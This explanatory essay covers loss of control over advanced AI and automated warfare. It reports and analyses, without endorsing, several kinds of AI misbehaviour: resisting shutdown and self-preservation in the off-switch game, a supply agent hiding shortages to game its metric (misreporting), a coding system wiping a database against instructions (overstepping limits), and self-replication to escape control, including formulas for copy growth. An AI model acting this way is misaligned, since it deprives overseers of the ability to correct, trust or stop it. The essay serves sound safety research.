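# Loss of control over advanced AI and the added danger of automated warfare

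## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) broadly means that AI systems act outside effective human direction and that control is hard or impossible to restore. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Today the worry centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and especially on AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little supervision. What an agent can do depends partly on its permissions, the actions it may take without asking. Automated warfare, in which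 machines carry out much of the sensing, target selection, planning or attack, extends the worry to systems that may carry weapons.

One case of an AI system escaping control is a naval drone that stops responding to its operator for three minutes during a test, then starts responding again. Engineers document and repair faults of this kind. A more extreme, hypothetical case is an AI system that spreads across data centres in several countries and pursues a goal that nobody gave it, and that no company or government can stop. In both cases, the people responsible for the machine cannot make it do otherwise. The distinction between them could depend on how long the episode lasts, how much harm it does, whether the machine resists, or whether anyone can end it. Specialists have not agreed on which of these defines loss of control.

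### Must control be unrecoverable?

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". They explicitly exclude everyday cases in which AI systems produce outputs that their developers or users did not want. The drone does not meet this definition because its operator regained control after a short wait.

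*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes loss of control in slightly different words, as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the same phrase. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the phrase leaves unclear whether loss of control includes cases where people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 wording of the International AI Safety Report includes such cases, while the Singapore wording still leaves the question open.

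The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, has no such condition. Its definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this would cover many things that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. That seems a fair reading of the whole document, though the definition itself doesn't include these requirements.

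Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also define loss of control without requiring that recovery be impossible. Their definition covers situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This suits a study of emergency response, because a definition limited to irrecoverable incidents would exclude those that responders could still reverse. They also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and they want governments and developers to agree on a shared definition.

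Some definitions are looser still. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would define loss of control to include any AI system behaving contrary to its operators' instructions. An AI-controlled drone could meet that definition within seconds of departing from its instructions. Other fields used the phrase before AI researchers did. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation, loss of control can mean that a remote pilot cannot command an unmanned aircraft. In defence, it can mean that an adversary has seized an autonomous or nuclear weapon. A military officer and an AI researcher could easily agree that loss of control is unacceptable while having different events in mind.

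Definitions also differ on whether loss of control includes people passively ceding it. The Singapore definition covers this as well as AI systems that actively undermine control. The International AI Safety Report makes the same distinction, but its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and over-reliance on AI is left partly to a chapter on human autonomy. Under the Singapore definition, an army whose officers gradually forget how to plan without software would be losing control, even if the software always worked as instructed.

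### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues respond to this muddle by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They went through 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 of these described an outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They placed the 12 on two axes:

- Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly.
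- Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. That means stopping the AI system from doing anything further, and also stopping whatever process it has already set off. Catching a row of dominoes in mid-fall counts as interrupting the harm. Standing the fallen ones up again does not.

The mildest degree is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database is an example. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control proper, and they put its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in losses. In a 2011 exercise, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

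Bounded loss of control lies above the threshold. It causes great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One example is a fictional scenario called "CyberChain Reaction", in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure and severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

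Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation. The least expensive costs around $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not properly apply to small failures. I think that inference is weaker than it looks, because people who write scenarios about future AI risk have little reason to invent one about a drone that stops following commands for three minutes. The count is good evidence of what these writers fear, but poor evidence of how serious a failure should be before a regulator or a navy calls it loss of control.

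The same war could pass from one degree of loss of control to another. Stix and colleagues give an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing as an example of bounded loss of control, since the devastation would in most cases stay geographically limited. They also give a nuclear winter that ruins agriculture for years as an example of an existential catastrophe, which would make the loss of control strict.

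The two axes are also less independent than they appear. Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both, and because the scenarios rarely give details on persistence, they enter the same dollar estimate twice. The score on each axis is

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

where $550 trillion marks the top of the scale. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62 for severity and therefore 62 for persistence, and every scenario lands on the same diagonal. For a blackout this may do little harm, since longer blackouts do tend to cost more. Weapons are a harder case. Suppose the silent drone is armed and fires on a foreign ship in its second minute. Its operator has it back a minute later, but the exchange of fire that it started may go on for weeks. Stopping the machine and stopping the process have come apart, and a chart with one number per event cannot show it.

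Stix and colleagues also leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain for their method. But they accept that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can later identify the day it happened.

### What control consists of

All these definitions take "control" more or less for granted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects to this and offers its own definition, under which a person is in control if they can choose goals that are plausibly reachable and would not come about anyway, and then reach them reliably. Someone who keeps a room at 20°C with a thermostat and a decent heater controls the room's temperature. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because nobody can win it reliably.

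This shifts attention from the machine to the people, and to whether they can still get what they set out to get. They may fail even if no AI has taken charge of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which lose some control of their work without any AI gaining it.

They hold that control has four requirements. Whoever is in charge must be able to set and change goals. A working control loop must repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. The whole arrangement needs enough capacity to respond to whatever gets in its way. And its parts must pursue goals that fit sufficiently well with the goals of the whole.

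### A headquarters with machines in it

A military headquarters is a useful example because its purpose is to provide command and control: the people, procedures and communications through which commanders direct forces. A headquarters might have orders to hold a bridge and keep its fire away from the town next to it.

Automated warfare uses two kinds of equipment. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People can supervise attacks in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, but the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing.

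**Setting goals.** If the government agrees a ceasefire for noon, the commander must be able to stop the fighting at noon. A commander can lose this ability without any dramatic event. Staff who adopt the software's plan every morning still sign the orders, but they may no longer be choosing what the orders are meant to achieve. For governments, Chin and colleagues list relying on AI recommendations when deciding to use force as one way AI could come to reset strategic goals.

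In a military control loop, drones, radar and reports from units do the sensing, the staff decides, and units and weapons intervene. An enemy can break the loop by jamming the radio links. Bad data can be worse than no data, because the loop keeps running and steers towards the wrong result. A human in the loop stands between decision and intervention. A human on the loop runs a second loop around the machine's own by watching the weapon, judging what it is doing and stopping it if necessary. That second loop needs a live connection and has to run faster than the weapon can do irreversible harm, so the drone's operator is not effectively on the loop during three minutes without contact.

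Keeping control requires capacity. A system must have enough responses, of enough strength and speed, to match the disturbances it faces, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Chin and colleagues give the example of a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand arriving together. Responses must also be available at the right time. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only office hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

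In the headquarters, the scarce capacity may be human attention. If the software proposes one target a minute and a proper check takes an officer 20 minutes, keeping up takes 20 officers. With only two, each has two minutes per target, and the humans in the loop are approving attacks without properly checking them. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, and only the latter counts, so a headquarters that never consults its skilled analysts gains no capacity from them.

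**Aligned parts.** Two goals are aligned, on this account, if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. For example, if developers reward targeting software for the number of vehicles it destroys, the software might score very well while also shelling a town. AI researchers use misalignment more narrowly, to mean a system's tendency to act against what its developers or operators intend. In the broader sense, two human units can also be misaligned, for instance if one jams the frequencies the other needs for its drones.

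The last two requirements are in tension. Chin and colleagues observe that giving a system more freedom to act usually creates more room for misalignment, while rules that enforce alignment limit how it can respond. For example, a drone that must wait for orders is useless once the enemy jams its link. Permission to continue alone would keep it useful, but its operator could not call it back.

The drawback of this account is its breadth. It applies to a skidding truck or a broken thermostat as readily as to a rogue AI, and it leaves whoever sets the goals to judge what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". It can help locate a failure of control but does not measure how bad the failure is, so severity and persistence must still be considered separately.

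In warfare, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A headquarters can lose control of a drone for three minutes and still hold a bridge. A commander can also fail to achieve what the orders were for even though every machine obeys. This helps separate three dangers that people often confuse. The first is an AI system that works against its operators, which is a misaligned part inside their own organisation. The second is a gradual surrender of decisions to machines, which erodes people's ability to set goals even if no machine disobeys. The third is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. Two headquarters may each have full control of their own weapons and still end up in a larger war that neither wanted. Switching off a rogue machine would not help in that case, because every system is working as designed.

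## How could people lose control of advanced AI?

Suppose the headquarters at the bridge assigns an AI agent to keep its units supplied with fuel and ammunition. The staff could lose control of supply in at least four ways. The agent might hide shortages from them because its developers trained it to keep the number of reported shortages low. The staff might rely on it for so long that nobody remembers how to plan a convoy. Somebody with access might copy it, remove its safeguards and release it with their own instructions. Or a garbled entry in an inventory file might make it send every truck to the wrong depot, even though nothing is wrong with its goals.

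Researchers worry about much larger versions of all four: a misaligned system that acts against its operators, a gradual handover of decisions, deliberate release, and plain malfunction. No single precaution covers them all. Better training might stop the agent from hiding shortages, but it wouldn't help staff who have forgotten how to plan.

### A system that works against its operators

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions that must hold together before an AI system could actively take itself out of human control:

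- Capability: the system must be able to undermine control, for instance by concealing what it does, recognising when it is under test, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other machines.
- Propensity: it must tend to use those abilities in ways that lead to loss of control.
- Deployment environment: people must put it somewhere it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to do harm.

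In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet meet the capability condition. Systems had shown crude versions of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not combine the abilities over long periods in the real world. The abilities were already improving at that time, and the judgement predates the security incidents of summer 2026.

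Propensity is harder to assess, because testing what a system can do doesn't establish what it will do. Researchers often describe propensity in terms of goals, meaning results that a system's behaviour steers towards in many different situations. This definition doesn't assume that the system has feelings or wishes.

Developers train a frontier model, largely by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal they reward is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers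 rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is right. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The agent could have earned full reward by learning either to get the coin or to go to that place, and training could not distinguish between the two because they led to the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal, and its training scores would not have revealed the mistake.

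Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from examples like these, because many involve very simple agents, whereas language models have a good grasp of what people mean. He tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

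The exchange is decent evidence that the model could recognise a misspecified goal, but weaker evidence of how a system would act when strongly rewarded for doing the wrong thing. The supply agent might explain well why hiding shortages is wrong and still hide them. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit feedback that mistakenly rewards unwanted behaviour.

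### From a wrong goal to a bid for power

A wrong goal can be harmless, as when an agent runs to the wrong corner of a game. But the usual explanation for why systems with all sorts of wrong goals would end up working against people is instrumental goals, which are sought because they help with many other goals. Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

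Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. He then argues that, whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal, improves its own thinking, and acquires better technology and more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could have a reason to gather unlimited resources and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

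Joe Carlsmith built this idea into a longer argument in a 2021 report. Thorstad sets it out as six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can plan and act towards goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
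4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the disempowerment of all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's own version, each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so doubt about any of them lowers the probability of the conclusion. Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with almost any goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power, and a system with the wrong goal will also have a reason to seek it.

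The philosophical critics mostly dispute that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow admits that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that an agent might pursue some power and stop well short of ruling the world. Carlsmith's argument depends on the much stronger claim that many kinds of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish this.

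One reply is that seeking power would have such small downsides for a superintelligent system that the usual reasons not to seek it would not apply. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent does not want. Calling the downsides small therefore assumes something about the agent's desires, which is odd for anyone who has argued that those desires could be anything. This objection seems only partly right, because the chance of failing is also a downside, and a more capable system would presumably fail less often whatever it wanted.

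### What the formal results show

Gallow tests the thesis formally by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A function represents these desires by giving each way the world could be a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. Gallow asks whether there is any kind of option that Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing when she faces n options.

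Gallow finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay her. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

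Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He treats power as the range of prospects that an agent can bring about. A prospect, or lottery, assigns a probability to each final outcome. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries available in situation t, and u(l) the expected utility of lottery l, meaning the average value of its outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. The best the agent can do in t is then

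u(t) = max { u(l) : l ∈ L(t) }

Suppose one situation offers an agent every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus some more. Whatever the agent wants, the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, and for some goals it is better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because it can then always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

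Survival nearly fits this pattern, because an agent that is destroyed has only one lottery left, and an agent that survives could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing.

Few real choices are this simple, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, with three or more outcomes and no further information about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which ones they will choose. For example, an agent facing three possible outcomes might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and gives the other two a chance of 1/2 each. The boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3/5 and leaves the other two at 1/5 each.

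| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it with the veto | Chance of getting it with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 4/5 |
| One particular outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent takes the veto and the fussy one takes the boost. Neither option simply gives more power.

An earlier theorem, proved by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns the different ways of distributing the same rewards among an agent's possible future states. Under most of these distributions, the agent does at least as well by keeping its options open. Most also favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state.

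Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either the threat has an easy fix or, as seems more plausible, a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the dreams, so counting states is a poor guide to whether it would accept being switched off.

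Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. Gallow finds some tendency to do so. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires it. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. One reply to Southan's LessWrong post about the paper is that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, as humans roughly do. Such a system would have a reason to keep those values. Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin considers two existing accounts and finds both unsatisfactory.

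These mathematical results do not give the probability that a real AI system will seek power. Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent ignorance, but developers do not pick goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that training Sia for a task may well make her more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. Tarsney does not claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random, but he points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

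His most useful conclusion is that the argument is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because it then has a reason to want that power under almost any goal. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky, we learn much less from knowing that power is useful. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If every friend in a group would accept any pizza topping that anyone suggested, each of them has complete power over the choice. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

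*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI system could get close to absolute power through fully automated AI research. The paper imagines a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies of it designing the next generation. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that people would probably lose control of this process with today's safeguards, because they are unreliable even for the first step and nobody could safely rehearse the later ones. These are good reasons for caution, but it is a further assumption that faster research would produce a system able to overpower everyone else.

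Thorstad's criticism is also limited to the permanent disempowerment of all humanity. A bounded loss of control requires much less. If the supply agent served an entire army and hid shortages to protect its score, it could do great damage without any tendency to seek power over people.

### Handing decisions over

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control without any hostile AI system. In Chin and colleagues' summary, AI changes the incentives acting on the economy, culture and states, and each could independently drift away from what people want. In the end people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

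For example, a government that depends on income tax has a practical reason to keep its citizens in work and reasonably content. If it drew most of its revenue from automated companies instead, that reason would weaken, even if every machine did exactly what its owners asked.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process in business. AI systems start with emails and routine administration. Firms that let AI guide their decisions move faster, so their competitors have to follow. Human managers can't keep up with the new pace, so firms hand over whole projects, then departments, then supply chains. They take each step just to save some time or money, without ever deciding to give up authority. Eventually people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods.

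There is some evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These studies show effects on skill and attention, which are still very far from people losing the ability to direct a state or an economy.

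The larger claim depends heavily on how much human work AI replaces, and economists disagree about that. After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers often suffered hardship, but many eventually found new kinds of work at better pay. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, although other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. If employers and governments continue to need people, people will keep much of their bargaining power. But these studies cover systems that still needed human oversight for complex tasks, so they provide little evidence about systems that wouldn't need it.

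A firm or army whose AI systems do what it wants could take back the decisions it has handed to them. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about competition, one that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Rivals would then have to act together to reverse the process, and better alignment alone would not get them to do so. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, preventing AI from having too much influence and strengthening people's own.

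Some critics question whether giving up control is always a loss. Chin and colleagues discuss Sven Nyholm's argument that control over others, unlike self-control, is not necessarily good, and that the same may be true of some forms of control over AI. They also mention the argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. That may be true of humanity as a whole, which has never had a single decision-maker, but it is less convincing for a parliament that can repeal a law today and might one day be unable to.

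### Deliberate release

A person could also deliberately put an AI system beyond control. According to Bengio and colleagues, the motive could be malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to AI systems, which might lead someone to remove a system's restrictions on ethical grounds. They are very uncertain how common these motives are and whether people who have them could put future systems beyond control.

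One way people could lose control of advanced AI is if someone obtains a capable system without working safeguards, gives it an instruction such as "survive and spread", and lets it run. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person doing this would be enough. They cite ChaosGPT, an AI agent that was instructed to cause harm but proved ineffective. They suggest that a much more capable successor could copy the methods of North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. The AI might use the stolen money for more ambitious projects while keeping copies of itself in scattered data centres.

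If someone directly asked an AI system to preserve itself, much of the dispute over instrumental goals would no longer matter, because nobody would need to prove that an arbitrary goal leads to self-preservation. Aligning the system to follow its user's wishes would offer no protection, since it would follow that request too.

For one person to cause a loss of control by releasing a system, the system would still need the capability and opportunity to outlast everyone who tries to stop it, including defenders with their own AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That advantage would help a released system do damage, but it does not show that the system could survive efforts to stop it.

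### Malfunction without a wrong goal

Stix and colleagues use the term "pure malfunction" for cases where an AI system stops working as intended even though it is not misaligned. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Users found a string of characters so rare that the models never used it. When someone asked what the string referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute" instead.

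A malfunction becomes dangerous when an AI system already has, or could get, enough capability, access and permissions to cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues call this a state of vulnerability and compare it to sitting on a powder keg, which either misalignment or a pure malfunction could set off. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that a system has no unknown faults. Faults can also be correlated. If 100 headquarters use the same model to manage their supplies, the same kind of garbled entry could make all of them send trucks to the wrong depots.

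Stix and colleagues go further and argue that loss of control is implausible without some kind of malfunction, which they take to include misalignment. Gradual disempowerment, which they left out of their study, does not fit this claim because every system involved may be working as designed.

A pure malfunction would also not obviously lead to a lasting loss of control. A misaligned agent might hide its errors from the engineers, but a garbled inventory entry stays where it is until someone finds it. Lasting harm would have to come from what the fault set off before anyone noticed, or from people's inability to cope while engineers repaired the system. If the staff at the bridge still know how to plan a convoy, they may lose an afternoon to the misdirected trucks, but if they have forgotten, their units could run out of ammunition because of a fault that takes an hour to fix.

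## Why might control be hard to regain?

Control over an advanced AI system might be hard to regain for several reasons. The system might have a reason to prevent shutdown, copy itself to other machines, hide its aims until it is too late to intervene, or act faster than people can respond. Even if it does none of this, it might be so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. By contrast, an engineer can fix a garbled inventory entry in an hour because it stays in one place, doesn't change and doesn't resist correction, and the units at the bridge can wait that long for their trucks.

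These five arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while the others hold. For example, a system could spread to thousands of machines without resisting shutdown, and an army could depend completely on software that runs in only one building.

### A reason to prevent shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the case for survival as an instrumental goal: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell and three co-authors then asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It wants to do what is best for her but is unsure what U is. It moves first and has three options:

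- Act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- Switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is the value it expects from waiting, minus the value it expects from the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{ E[U], 0 }

E is the average over the robot's probability distribution for U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. When Δ is positive, the robot does best by leaving the switch working.

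Suppose the supply agent could take fuel from the town beside the bridge. It assigns a 0.6 probability to the commander welcoming this, an outcome worth +10, and a 0.4 probability to her being appalled, an outcome worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the commander reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is 6 more than switching off, the better of the other two options, so Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

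An agent that is certain of the payoff no longer has this incentive. If it is sure that the fuel is worth +10, acting at once and waiting for a reliable commander both give 10, so Δ is 0. If it then expects even slight human error, it does better by not asking. For example, if the commander wrongly refuses one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9.

Human error can also remove the incentive when the agent is uncertain, but what the agent does then depends on what it believes about the action. Suppose the commander makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. The payoffs are still +10 and −20.

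| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate above which waiting stops being best | What the agent does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

In the original example, an unreliable commander makes the agent useless but not dangerous. A more confident agent bypasses her, and the more confident it is, the fewer mistakes she has to make before it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. A very capable system might likewise treat an officer who has two minutes to check each target as too unreliable to switch it off.

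Later work generalized this result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. Ignorance can do as much damage as irrationality, because even a perfectly rational commander will sometimes allow the wrong action if they don't know that the town's hospital runs on the same fuel.

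Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Ryan Carey's objection that a robot with mistaken initial beliefs about human values or rationality can resist correction even though its designers built it to be uncertain.

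The most important assumption may be that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. Her veto is useful information only to an agent whose goal depends on what she wants. If training has given the supply agent the goal of keeping the count of reported shortages low, as in the earlier example, the commander's disapproval contains no information about how to achieve it.

An agent might also learn to defer through training, without being uncertain about its goals. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's view that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly produce systems that keep accepting correction. But this behaviour would have to carry over from training to situations where resisting might work, and the coin example shows that learned behaviour does not always carry over.

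The shutdown argument applies only to a system that plans towards goals and either has the wrong goals or trusts its own judgement more than ours. The system must also be able to interfere with its off switch, so even a strong incentive to resist matters little if the switch is a circuit breaker in a locked room.

### Copies on other machines

Securing the computers an AI agent started on could become irrelevant if the agent copies itself elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent leaves those computers and begins to replicate, there is "no single off switch". Whether people can then get rid of it depends on whether they can remove copies faster than it makes new ones.

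Suppose each copy makes g new copies a day, on average, and defenders then remove a fraction r of all the copies. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

N = N₀ × [(1 + g)(1 − r)]ᵗ

If each AI copy produces an average of g new copies a day and defenders remove a fraction r of all copies daily, the population shrinks only if r is greater than g/(1 + g). For example, suppose there are 100 copies at first and every two produce one more each day, so that g is 0.5. Defenders must then remove more than a third of the copies daily. If they remove 30%, the population grows by 5% a day and reaches about 430 after a month. If they remove 40%, it shrinks by 10% a day, leaving about four copies after a month and less than one after 44 days.

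Delay makes control harder to regain. If the defenders take ten days to notice the problem, they face about 5,770 copies instead of 100. Removing 40% a day, they now need 83 days to eliminate them all.

The formula probably overstates how easily defenders could remove the last copies, because it assumes that they are as easy to find as the first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference would outcompete the others, making the population harder to remove over time. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on, such as through modified instructions. Exact duplicates share the same weaknesses, so a defender who finds a way to detect one can detect them all.

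The formula also overstates the AI system's ability to spread, because it sets no limit on the number of copies. In practice, each copy needs suitable chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives examples of smaller models that run on one or two data-centre chips, which cost between $1 and $8 an hour to rent. At $5 to $8 an hour per copy, 5,770 copies would cost roughly $700,000 to $1.1 million a day. A system could steal computing time instead of paying for it, but the owners might notice that their machines had slowed down.

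The most capable models are large and may need specialised equipment and far more hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run) of the top openly available models take up around one terabyte. Sending that much data at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours. This would slow each round of copying and make it easier to notice, but it wouldn't stop a system that could wait.

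If an AI could reach only 1,000 suitable machines, at most 1,000 copies could run at once. That would limit the damage but might not end the loss of control. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He considers the release of autonomous AI models almost impossible to reverse. A government that deleted every copy within its borders might be unable to prove this to its rivals, who would then have a reason to keep their own.

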